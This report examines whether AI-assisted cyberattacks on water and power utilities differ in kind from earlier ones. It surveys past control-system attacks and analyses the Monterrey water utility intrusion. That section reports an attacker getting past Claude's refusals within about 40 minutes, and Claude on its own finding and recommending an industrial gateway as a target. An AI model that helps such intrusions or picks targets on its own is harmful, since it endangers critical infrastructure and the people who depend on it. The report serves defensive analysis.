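# Are AI-enabled cyberattacks on water and power utilities new in kind, or cheaper and faster versions of old ones?

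## What is an attack on a utility, and what would count as new in kind?

A cyberattack on a water or electricity utility is an attempt to use its computers to steal from it, extort it or interrupt its supply. Such attacks are older than today's AI models, but since early 2026 investigators have found attackers using AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. In August, the NSA (2026), a US intelligence agency, and other agencies warned about AI-generated scripts for attacking Siemens industrial controllers.

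Experts disagree about how much this changes. Dragos, which sells industrial security, holds that current models give attackers no new capability against industrial equipment and mainly save them time and effort. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports much the same view from specialists at several other security vendors. The agencies behind the August warning called the scripts "an evolution in threat actor capabilities", as quoted by the security news site Breached.Company. Nick Andersen, who heads cybersecurity at CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sees AI as the next step in a long fall in the cost of attacking. But he also warned that attackers can now scale up in ways defenders are not used to handling, as Kauffman reports in *CISA executive warns OT sector*. These sources largely agree that AI makes attacks cheaper, but disagree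 about whether a large enough fall in cost changes the threat to utilities. Judging that requires knowing roughly how a plant works.

### How a utility runs its equipment

Operational technology (OT) is engineers' term for the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as distinct from the office IT that handles billing and email. At a utility, most of the OT is an industrial control system (ICS), meaning the controllers, screens and software that run the physical process.

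A town might have a water tank on a hill and a pump that fills it. A sensor in the tank measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump, reads the sensor and follows a stored program that starts the pump when the water falls to a low mark and stops it when the water reaches a high mark. The two marks are set points, which staff choose and can change. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement of sensor, controller and moving part a control loop, and a treatment works or power station contains many of them. The loop can run without anyone watching it. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, gives nearly the same example, in which the control system monitors tank levels and turns pumps on or off to move water, add chemicals or adjust pressure.

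Staff see the loop on an operator screen (engineers say human-machine interface, or HMI), which shows the level and lets them change the set points or start the pump. A utility with equipment at many sites adds SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which is control-centre software that collects readings from every site over radio, telephone or cable and can send commands back. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. Wyman (2017), in *Consider the consequences*, points out that controllers usually keep working if the supervisory system fails, but operators can command nothing remotely once the controllers are down. Wyman is a control engineer at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and earlier built a SCADA system for a Californian water utility.

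A power network has the same parts, with breakers in place of valves. SCADA covers the transmission and distribution lines, and protective relays in the field can act on their own programming without waiting for the control centre. A power station normally has its own control system, which exchanges data with the grid's SCADA so that output matches demand. Failures can spread much further through a power network than through a water system. NIST describes a scenario in which the loss of monitoring and control takes a big generating unit offline, the imbalance spreads, and the resulting blackout also stops water treatment. Water supply is more scattered. Hinchman counts over 153,000 drinking water and 16,500 wastewater systems in the United States, and a failure in one of them will often stay within one town, though it may also affect a hospital or power plant there.

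Control systems used to be isolated and used proprietary protocols on special hardware. Utilities have since connected them to ordinary networks because a pump may be an hour's drive away and managers want production figures at their desks. The connections and barriers between the office network and the control network make up the IT-OT boundary, which an intruder who starts in the office network has to cross. An intruder doesn't have to cross it to reach an exposed device, which is a controller or operator screen that anyone can reach directly from the public internet. Devices are often exposed because a utility or its contractor set up remote access and left it open.

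Water-system control screens vary in how much they let people do without a login. *Testimony of Virginia Wright* (Wright, 2026), also from Idaho National Laboratory, describes an October 2024 search by the internet-scanning company Censys that found just under 400 such screens running the same software. Of these, 95 required a login, 264 let anyone view the system but not control it, and 40 let anyone do both. Censys told the vendor and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and by May 2025 fewer than 6% could still be viewed or controlled without a login.

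### Breaking in and causing harm are separate tasks

Breaking in is most of an attack on an office network, because the thief or extortionist wants the data. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) treats intrusion as only the first of two stages in an attack on a plant's control system, and much of the later literature follows it. In the first stage, which looks like ordinary espionage, attackers get in, stay in and learn how the system is laid out. In the second, they develop something that will affect this particular process, test it on similar equipment and only then deliver it. Months can pass between the two stages, since development and testing take time and happen out of the defender's sight. Attackers can skip the first stage if the plant has exposed devices, but they can skip the second only if they don't much care what happens.

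Assante and Lee rank simple disruption, such as making a control system unresponsive, as far easier than manipulating a process in a designed way. Doing that while keeping the option of coming back is harder still. Designed effects require knowledge of the plant as well as of the computers. An intruder can find some of that knowledge on the network, in the operator's displays and the controllers' programs, but Wyman notes that the network does not show how the engineers built the physical half of the loop. An intruder may read both of the tank's set points off a screen and still not know how large the tank is, whether a second pump feeds the same main, or where the water goes if the tank overflows.

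Then there are the safeguards. Wyman describes them as layers, which engineers put in place against accidents and which work against attackers to a varying degree:

- The controller has interlocks, rules that stop a pump before it damages itself. Some interlocks are plain mechanical switches, and no one can alter those over a network.
- Alarms alert an operator, who can step in. This works only as long as the screens show the truth, and an intruder who controls them may be able to hide what is happening.
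- Hazardous plants such as refineries and nuclear stations add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and controllers that forces a shutdown. Less hazardous operations usually do without one.
- Relief valves, breakers and spillways limit the damage whatever the cause.

One operator joked to Wyman that no attacker could do more damage than he and his colleagues had already done by mistake. Wyman takes the joke half seriously. Because of the protective layers, most mistakes lead to nothing worse than a mess to clean up, and an attacker who wants a serious effect often has to disable or bypass several of them. But one intrusion may reach all the digital layers together, which an honest mistake would hardly ever do.

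Staff who can run equipment by hand are also a safeguard. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes a cyberattack in the summer of 2026 that interrupted the water supply in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700. The town drew on a reserve tank, workers took manual control of the pump, and the water was running again in a couple of hours. Wright says manual operation has limited the harm from attacks across the water sector, and calls it one of the benefits of old equipment. She worries that utilities will lose this ability as they modernise.

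Green, Krotofil and Abbasi begin *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017) by observing that people have called exploiting control systems "both easy and impossible". Much of the contradiction comes from treating two tasks as one. Reaching a badly protected controller can be easy, but making an unfamiliar plant do a chosen thing is hard. A claim that AI "helps attackers" therefore means little unless we know which task it helps with.

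### Opportunistic and tailored attacks

In an opportunistic attack, the attacker targets whatever weakly protected device they can find, with little knowledge of the plant behind it. FBI, CISA and NSA's *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure* (December 2025) describes groups that work this way. According to the advisory, they choose whichever victims are available, often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt, and exaggerate the results online. Some research whose device they have entered only afterwards, and even then they often name the wrong victim.

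The agencies report that such attacks have caused physical damage in some cases, though no injuries as of that advisory. In 2024, according to EPA and CISA (2024), pro-Russia hacktivists pushed pumps and blowers at US water and wastewater plants beyond their normal operating range and locked out the operators, forcing them to switch to manual control. So an attacker who understands nothing of the process can still cause a physical effect, but cannot choose or predict it.

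An attacker builds a tailored attack for one plant or grid, using knowledge of its equipment and physical process. This requires both of Assante and Lee's stages in full. The December 2015 blackout in Ukraine, which Wyman says affected close to 225,000 people for up to six hours, took planning, skill and a strong grasp of how the grid worked.

Few known tools are built to attack industrial control systems (ICS). Wylie (2025) counted nine as of June 2025 in *Understanding ICS Malware*, a Dragos white paper. To be counted, software had to interact with industrial equipment or protocols, have a malicious purpose and be able to do harm in a control network. Wylie treats code that fails the last condition as broken or unfinished, and calls it "potential" ICS malware at most. The count is one company's, and it covers tools rather than attacks, so it excludes ransomware and misuse of a plant's own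 software. The condition that the code must work is still a useful test for AI-written tools.

AI could affect the two kinds of attack differently. It might let opportunists target more devices in less time, and it might supply expertise that someone attempting a tailored attack lacks. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that attackers once might have had to obtain a device, or study its manuals, before they could target it. A language model can plausibly shorten that work, since the manuals are general and many are public. But a tailored attack also requires knowing how a particular town has connected its tank, pump and mains, which the manuals don't describe.

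### Five tests for novelty

"New" can mean several things, and much of the public argument switches between these meanings. The five tests below are this report's own and have no official standing. Each is a single question about an attack.

The *method* test is whether the technique or the flaw is new. A vulnerability that neither the maker nor the defenders knew of counts for something, though people have always found new flaws without AI. A type of technique with no precedent would count for much more. New code for an old technique does not count, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It matters for this test that the August warning about Siemens controllers names no new vulnerability, as the consultancy 1898 & Co. notes in *Active threat targeting Siemens S7 Series programmable logic controllers*.

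The test for *physical effect* is whether the harm is of a new type. A longer outage of a familiar kind would not qualify. The harm must be compared with what attackers have actually caused, because lists of what they might do have been broad for years. Assante and Lee's list ranges from blocking the operator's view of the system to tampering with safety systems.

Under the *attacker* test, an attack is new in kind if the same people could not have carried it out without AI. The test depends on uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do, so it is hard to apply when nobody knows who the attacker was. Suspected Iranian hackers have studied US infrastructure and its controllers for a long time, according to Axios. If AI saves such a group a week, it has only made them faster, but a novice who can now carry out a tailored attack is a new attacker.

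*Scale* concerns whether attackers hit more sites at once, or hit them faster, than in earlier campaigns. The evidence must also show that the attackers used AI and that it accounted for the increase in scale, since a large campaign against exposed devices may need no AI.

*Direction* is whether the software chooses targets or acts without a person deciding. It concerns AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them carry out a series of actions. A computer virus also acts without a person operating it, but its author decides in advance what it will look for and what it will do when it finds it. An agent that picks out a control system its user never mentioned goes a step further, and one that then operated the equipment without approval would go much further.

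An attack is new in kind in the strict sense if its method or physical effect has not appeared in any earlier attack. The other three questions show where making attacks cheaper or easier might produce a difference in kind. If most people were held back by a lack of expertise, removing the need for it may change how many people attack, and who they are, even if each attack still looks like one from 2015. The defence may also stop working once there are enough attacks. Braham needed a few workers and a couple of hours. Wright says many water utilities depend on outside engineering firms, and a firm that can rescue one client in an afternoon may not be able to rescue thirty.

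A "no" on any of the five means only that no public case has passed so far. Hinchman told Congress in May 2026 that national rules for reporting cyber incidents were still under development and that the full scope of incidents at US water systems was unknown.

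## What could attackers do to water and power utilities without AI?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, attackers had blacked out parts of Ukraine, spilled sewage into Australian creeks and wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran. Over the next two years, attackers stopped pumps, made a water tank overflow and cut off heating in a Ukrainian city in midwinter. AI models were available by then, but the published accounts of those later attacks describe nothing that needed one. To count as new, an attack that uses AI has to go beyond these cases in at least one respect.

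### Attacks built for one grid or plant

Researchers uncovered Stuxnet in 2010, and Wylie lists it as the first malware made for control systems. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Reporters have widely attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. Maschmeyer estimates in *The Subversive Trilemma* that it took five years to develop. Natanz is not a utility, but Stuxnet shows that malware could already destroy machinery by 2010.

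On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional distribution companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another. *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, by Lee and Conway, who both helped investigate the attack, treats it as the first cyberattack on civilian power infrastructure. CISA's alert, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, relies on a US team's interviews with staff at the companies and other organisations, because the team could not examine the technical evidence itself. According to those interviews, several people opened breakers remotely through legitimate software and then wiped computers to slow the recovery. Staff restored the power by hand, but all three companies were still running under constraints when the alert came out the following February. The US government formally blamed Russia in 2021.

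Maschmeyer, a political scientist who interviewed 23 people in Ukraine, reconstructs the nineteen months of preparation for the blackout. The hackers belonged to a group that researchers call Sandworm, which US indictments link to Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence (the GRU). They sent their first deceptive emails in May 2014, took about five months to reach the control systems, and spent another fourteen learning to operate them. They were also lucky, because all the affected companies had noticed the intrusion months before the blackout but none reported it or acted on it.

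A year later Sandworm attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv with purpose-built malware, which researchers call CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016 the substation lost 202.9 megawatts, enough by Maschmeyer's estimate for around 600,000 Ukrainian households. Staff switched to manual control and restored power in 75 minutes. The hackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it, but a mistake in their code made those commands useless. SecurityWeek reports Dragos' view that the outage might have lasted months or longer if the attack had fully worked and damaged transmission equipment. Joe Slowik, who wrote the Dragos analysis, added that other protections might still have prevented the damage. Maschmeyer puts the preparation time at 31 months, but he counts from the same May 2014 emails as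 for the first attack, so the second took one year more.

Sandworm made two further attempts on the grid in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion. In April, Ukraine's government said it had stopped an attack planned for 8 April on a grid serving 2 million people. CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* (2022) reports that the hackers first gained access in February and had built a new version of Industroyer by 23 March. According to a preliminary Ukrainian report, the hackers briefly switched off nine substations, but officials later said that at most one power line had briefly lost power.

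The second attempt came on 10 October 2022. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Sandworm misused functions already present in the victim's SCADA software instead of using custom malware for the control system. Mandiant calls the technique novel and thinks the hackers may have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months. An unplanned outage followed, while Russian missiles were hitting the grid. Nobody has published how many people the outage affected. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, doubts whether the hack caused an outage at all. He cites Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official involved in the investigation, who told him it was unclear whether the hack or the missiles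 were responsible.

The October attack is probably the best baseline among the Ukrainian cases, because it shows how much faster attackers can get without AI. The two-month figure covers only the work on the control system, so it isn't directly comparable with the nineteen months before the 2015 blackout. The whole intrusion lasted at least four months, which is still much shorter. Maschmeyer credits the reduction to experience, as Sandworm had already attacked the same make of SCADA software in 2016. Speed alone is therefore poor evidence that AI helped a later attacker. A new technique is also poor evidence, since Sandworm's own people came up with the one used in October.

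By April 2022, someone had also built a reusable toolkit that could work on many different plants. US agencies warned that month about Pipedream, which can attack controllers from Omron, Schneider Electric and other makers. S&P Global reported that Dragos and Mandiant believed a state had made it and had not yet deployed it. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Dragos thinks its makers were targeting electricity and gas companies in the United States and Europe. Dragos' chief executive, Robert M. Lee, called it the closest US infrastructure had ever come to going offline. That is a strong claim about software nobody had used, and Lee's company sells protection against it.

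Pipedream was the seventh of the nine tools on Wylie's list. The last two are from 2024, so about two new tools had appeared every three years. Attacks on safety equipment also have a precedent. In 2017 TRISIS, another tool on the list, repeatedly shut down a Saudi oil and gas site by interfering with its safety system. None of the first seven tools had disrupted a water utility, according to Dragos' *US Water & Wastewater Cyber Threat Perspective*, which covers events up to 2023.

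### Insiders and exposed devices

Attackers have affected water systems with much less effort. Vitek Boden had spent about two years as a contractor's site supervisor on the sewage control system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. He resigned, and the council then refused him a job. In revenge, according to Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, he drove around the district with stolen radio equipment on at least 46 occasions between February and April 2000 and sent false commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, and marine life died. A court sentenced him to two years in jail. The system had no cyber defences, so Boden needed little hacking skill, but he did know the plant. Witnesses testified that the culprit probably knew it better than the council's own technical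 staff.

Dragos counts 27 publicly disclosed cyber events at American water utilities from 2006 to 2023, of which only three affected operations. Insiders were also responsible for two of these, at a California canal authority in 2007 and a rural water district in Kansas in 2019. The third took place in Oldsmar, Florida, and may not have been an attack.

On 5 February 2021 a worker at Oldsmar's treatment plant saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a chemical that controls acidity, go from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. The worker changed it back. Three days later, according to CyberScoop, local officials announced a hack at a press conference, while noting that other safety systems would have prevented any real harm. In 2023 ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* reported that the FBI and the former manager, Al Braithwaite, now thought an employee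 had probably caused the incident. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *Oldsmar water facility attack potentially overblown but risks persist*, Braithwaite said the FBI had found no evidence of access from outside, and that the employee praised for catching the change was probably just "banging on his keyboard". Dragos lists Oldsmar as a verified attack, but if Braithwaite is right, the list contains no case of an outsider disrupting the operations of a US water utility.

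A clearer case came soon after, on 25 November 2023, when a group calling itself Cyber Av3ngers got into a controller made by the Israeli company Unitronics at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies say the group is affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to WHYY's *Pa. water authority one of several organizations breached by Iran-affiliated hackers*, workers temporarily stopped pumping at a remote station that regulates pressure for two nearby towns, then ran it by hand. The hackers left a message calling all Israeli-made equipment a legal target. Secureworks, a firm that sells security services, describes the campaign as global and likely opportunistic in *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. The attackers seem to have targeted Aliquippa because it used a Unitronics controller.

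Within weeks, an attack on the pumping system of a small private water scheme in the Erris area of western Ireland had worse effects, leaving a reported 180 people without water for two days. SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack on Irish Utility Cuts Off Water Supply for Two Days* describes the technical details as murky. The local newspaper identified the equipment as "Eurotronics", which may be a mistake for Unitronics.

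In January 2024 a water tank overflowed in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people. City officials told reporters that it ran over for 30 to 45 minutes before staff took manual control, and that no customer lost water. A group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility and posted a video. The US Treasury sanctioned two of its members that July.

The FBI, CISA and NSA name this group and three others in their December 2025 advisory on pro-Russia hacktivists. The agencies think that Unit 74455, the GRU unit behind Sandworm, probably supported the group's creation in 2022. The unit may therefore have contributed to both the most elaborate attacks on utilities and some of the crudest. Another of the four, Sector16, is a novice group formed in January 2025. All four look for poorly protected control screens on the internet, and their victims have ranged from water plants to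 dairy farms. Victims most often report a temporary loss of view, which means operators can no longer follow the process on their screens and have to run it by hand. Victims may also have to pay for downtime and for a programmer to restore the controllers. The agencies call the groups' methods inexpensive and easy to copy, and expect them to spread.

The attack on heating in Lviv, also in January 2024, falls between these simple attacks and Sandworm's. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for almost two days in sub-zero weather. Dragos, which discovered the malware and named it FrostyGoop, later reported that the attackers may have had access since the previous April. They wrote their own software, but it relied on Modbus, a common protocol that controllers from many makers support. Wylie recalls that people asked Dragos why FrostyGoop counted as industrial malware when published research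 tools for Modbus did not. He distinguishes them by what FrostyGoop was meant to do. That people asked suggests the code was not far beyond what researchers had already made public.

### Access without disruption

Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, has broken into American utilities but, as far as anyone has reported, has switched nothing off. CISA, the NSA and the FBI said in February 2024 that it had entered the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies inferred that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis or war, mainly because many of the victims hold little that a spy would want. China denies involvement.

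One of the victims was the small public utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, which the utility hired, reported in 2025 that the intruders had stayed for more than 300 days and had taken data on operating procedures and the grid's layout, the kind of information needed to tailor an attack. A capable state could therefore already stay hidden in a utility's network for months, and an AI-assisted intrusion that stops at the same point doesn't pass the tests for method or physical effect.

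### Why there were so few

The table compares the attacks in which equipment stopped or operated incorrectly. It leaves out Oldsmar, and it leaves out the April 2022 attempt because that attempt had so little effect.

| Attack | Physical effect | Duration | Known preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | 800,000 litres of sewage spilled | At least 46 occasions over eight weeks | About two years' work on the system |
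| Western Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power | Up to 6 hours | 19 months |
| Kyiv, 2016 | 202.9 megawatts lost | 75 minutes | 12 months more |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Outage of unknown size, cause disputed | Unknown | At least 4 months |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | One pumping station on manual control | Not reported | Unknown |
| Erris, 2023 | 180 people without water | 2 days | Unknown |
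| Muleshoe, 2024 | One tank overflowed | 30 to 45 minutes | Unknown |
| Lviv, 2024 | Over 600 buildings without heat | Almost 2 days | Perhaps 9 months |

States spent months or years on the attacks that affected many people, while the quick attacks on exposed devices affected a town at most. The larger attacks did not consistently cause longer outages. People in Erris went without water for far longer than anyone in Kyiv went without power, presumably because a grid company has crews on call and a village water scheme does not. The 2015 blackout was still much bigger in total, with at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost supply, compared with fewer than 9,000 person-hours in Erris.

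Lack of skill is the best-supported explanation for the small number of large attacks. Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effect and control over it, so gaining more of one usually means losing some of another. He tests this on five Russian operations in Ukraine. In 2014, hackers attacked the election commission's computers after only two or three months' work, and failed because they had overlooked its backups. The most ambitious attack on the grid, in 2016, was also the one the hackers bungled. Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and a single group carried out four of them. But they show that one of the world's most capable hacking teams needed a long time and still made elementary mistakes. The defenders' skill also mattered, and by 2024 Maschmeyer saw a strong case that it was the main reason Ukraine had not suffered worse.

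But skill can't explain why there weren't more small attacks, since novices have managed them. Motive is a more convincing explanation. The agencies say that the pro-Russia groups mainly want notoriety, and a group can get that from a screen recording and an exaggerated claim without learning how the plant works. Motive probably limits attacks by states too. Russian missile strikes cut off power to millions of Ukrainians, so a hack that takes months to prepare and cuts power to one district for an hour adds little. Maschmeyer finds that Russia's wartime hackers turned mostly to simple data-wiping programs, which they could prepare in weeks and reuse. AI could make a tailored attack cheaper, but an attacker would still need a reason to choose it over a missile strike or a screen recording.

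The evidence that attackers feared retaliation is thinner. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, states seem reluctant to risk a world war over hacking. Volt Typhoon's restraint and the fact that nobody used Pipedream fit that idea, but they fit equally well with a state saving its access for a war. From February 2022 Russia was already at war with Ukraine and had little further retaliation to fear from it, yet Russian hackers still achieved almost nothing against the Ukrainian grid. Fear of retaliation can't have been what mainly held them back there, though it may still matter a good deal to a government considering an attack on the United States.

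There may have been more attacks than anyone has counted. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) analyses just fifteen malicious incidents, all disclosed and documented. Some victims keep quiet, as the Ukrainian power companies did about the intrusions they had noticed. Others may not recognise an attack; engineers at Maroochy at first blamed faulty installation. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) quotes an expert who understood why some organisations stay silent and who praised Oldsmar for speaking out. But the attack Oldsmar announced probably never took place, and hacktivists regularly claim more than they have done, so the count can also be too high. A city-wide blackout is hard to hide, so the short list of large attacks is fairly trustworthy. The number of small ones is much less certain, and if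 it rises, the cause could as easily be better reporting as AI.

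## What did AI do in the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility?

Investigators of the Monterrey intrusion have the attacker's conversations with the AI model, whereas they usually have to infer AI use from indirect signs. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the conversations in public view while testing new ways to observe hackers at work.

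The campaign against Mexican public bodies ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, after some preparation in November. In January the attacker got into the office network of Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, the metropolitan area's water and drainage utility. Gambit published its first post on 24 February and its technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. At Gambit's request, Dragos examined the intrusion at the utility and published its findings in May.

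Gambit's technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, lists nine victims, including Monterrey's water utility but no electricity company.

### The wider campaign

The table shows what Gambit says the attacker took from each victim, or which systems the attacker entered. The figures come from SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the technical report. The last column gives each organization's response, as Claims Journal and SC Media reported it.

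| Public body | Taken or entered, according to Gambit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records; 305 servers | Dismissed the report |
| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter-card records | Said it had found no breach |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property-owner records | No immediate comment |
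| State of Jalisco | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
| State of Michoacán | 2.28 million property records | No immediate comment |
| State of Tamaulipas | The system that manages user accounts | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City health department | An email server | None reported |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 supplier bids | No immediate comment |

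Gambit thinks the attacker was after the identities of government employees, though it isn't clear what the attacker did with them. At the tax authority, the attacker also built a way to look up live records and a system for forging tax certificates. The water utility lost little by comparison. Its purchasing records could be useful for fraud, but not for operating its pumps.

Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million taxpayer records can't represent that many living taxpayers. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) calls the records "identities", but companies, dead people and duplicates may account for the difference.

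Published counts of the victims also differ. Claims Journal named eight in February, and Gambit's April list adds the health department. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, from Security Affairs, reports ten agencies and a financial institution. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts eleven government organisations plus the water utility. The counts probably differ partly because investigators were still working through the material when the first stories came out, and partly because the sources define a victim differently. Gambit says the attacker planted malicious software across 20 agencies of the Jalisco state government, which could count as one victim or as many. For Tamaulipas and the health department, it lists systems the attacker entered but no stolen records, so a count of data thefts would leave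 both out.

The denials are a more serious problem than the counts. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and Jalisco said the breach had affected only federal networks. In December Mexican officials had announced that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but Claims Journal could not establish whether these were the same breaches. A public body has a reason to deny a breach, and it may not have noticed one. But an attacker's records can also be wrong, because a language model sometimes reports success when it has failed. Outsiders can't tell whether Jalisco or the electoral institute was breached without seeing the allegedly stolen data.

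As far as the published accounts show, the water utility has neither confirmed nor denied the intrusion. It did not immediately comment in February, and the trade-press stories about Dragos' findings include no statement from it.

### What each model did

The attacker worked mainly with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that can run commands on a computer. According to SOCRadar, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, and Claude ran 5,317 commands in response. Gambit attributes about 75% of the commands run remotely on victims' systems to Claude.

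The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis. It processed data from the tax authority's 305 servers and produced 2,597 reports, which helped the attacker decide what to do next with Claude. Gambit's 75% therefore measures only one kind of work, and there is no matching figure for GPT's share. It also doesn't mean that AI was behind every break-in. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's finding that the attacker compromised several of the victims manually, which suggests the attacker could already hack without AI.

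At first, Claude warned the user about malicious intent and objected to an instruction to delete logs, saying that legitimate testers don't need to hide what they do. Gambit Security says the attacker got past these refusals in about 40 minutes. SOCRadar says the first successful break-in to a live government server also happened within those 40 minutes. An Anthropic representative told Claims Journal that Claude continued to refuse some requests during the campaign.

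An Anthropic representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative also said that Anthropic uses such cases to train Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse. Anthropic had little to gain by confirming that a customer had used its product to steal from a government, so its statement is some of the best evidence that the conversations are genuine.

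OpenAI's response is harder to reconcile with Gambit's account. The company said that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. But Gambit describes thousands of reports that GPT-4.1 wrote about stolen system data. Both could be true if the model refused openly hostile requests but agreed to analyze the data, a task that may have looked like routine administration. OpenAI made its statement in February, before Gambit published the full technical report, and may have been responding to a narrower claim.

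### From the office network towards the control system

Dragos examined more than 350 files from the recovered material, most of them AI-written scripts for the attack. It concluded that Claude had also done most of the technical work at the water utility, planning the intrusion and writing, testing and correcting the tools, while GPT processed the data that came back and wrote it up in Spanish.

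Once inside the office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Within hours Claude had identified a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between plant equipment and office computers. From inside the company, staff could open the gateway's web page for monitoring and controlling equipment. The gateway was therefore part of the IT-OT boundary, where office systems (IT) connect to the systems that run the plant (OT).

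The attacker had not asked Claude to look for the gateway. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude found it during a broad search, rated it as valuable because it belonged to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target. Claude then read the vendor's documentation and directed two rounds of automated login attempts. All of them failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had entered the control systems or seen readings from them.

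It's hard to know how close the attempt came to causing harm. A successful login might have shown the attacker some tank levels or let them send commands, depending on how the utility had set up the gateway. To cause a specific effect, they would still have had to complete all of Assante and Lee's second stage, and neither Claude nor the attacker is known to have begun that work. But the pro-Russia hacktivists have stopped and damaged equipment they didn't understand, so an attacker who wanted to cause harm could still have done so after logging in.

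Accounts of the office network breach differ in emphasis. Dragos calls it a significant compromise. SOCRadar, following Gambit, says the attacker tried several ways of spreading further and that the network held up better than other victims' did, thanks to careful maintenance and password practices. The short list of stolen records fits SOCRadar's account. The utility may also have been breached before. TecnetOne's *Mexico’s Water Infrastructure Under Cyberattack*, a vendor's blog post and a weak source, says that ransomware attackers stole data from the utility in July 2025. If so, breaking into its office network didn't require an unusual attacker.

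Dragos was more impressed by the speed. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept revising it as parts failed. A second tool went from a basic version to professional quality in two days. Dragos judged that AI cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours. Elsewhere in the campaign, Gambit's records show that Claude edited one script eight times in seven minutes.

Dragos' estimate draws on its analysts' experience of studying intrusions, but nobody has timed a person doing the same job. The time saved also depends on how the attacker would have worked without AI. A human attacker would probably not have written 17,000 lines from scratch. The techniques in the program were already public, so an experienced hacker might have adapted existing tools, and the time saved could then be much smaller. It could be larger for a less experienced person who could not have adapted them. Estimating how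 much time AI saves attackers in general would require evidence from more than one intrusion.

### How far to trust the investigators

The use of AI in this intrusion is better documented than in most cases. The conversations and scripts survive, including the prompts, commands and results, and Anthropic has confirmed the misuse. An investigator who has only a piece of malware must judge from its style whether a model wrote it.

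Nearly all the published detail comes from two companies, Gambit and Dragos, which worked on the same set of recovered files, so agreement between reports is not independent confirmation. SOCRadar summarises Gambit, while SecurityWeek and Cybersecurity Dive rely mostly on Dragos. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice from an information-sharing body for the water sector, also relies mostly on Dragos.

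Both companies also had something to sell. Gambit published its first findings when it announced that it had raised $61 million from investors. In its February post, it argues that preventing break-ins no longer works and that organisations should concentrate on recovering from them, which is Gambit's line of business. It adds that no amount of spending on prevention would have made the attack impossible. That may be true of the campaign as a whole, but Gambit's own evidence from Monterrey suggests that ordinary precautions limited the damage there.

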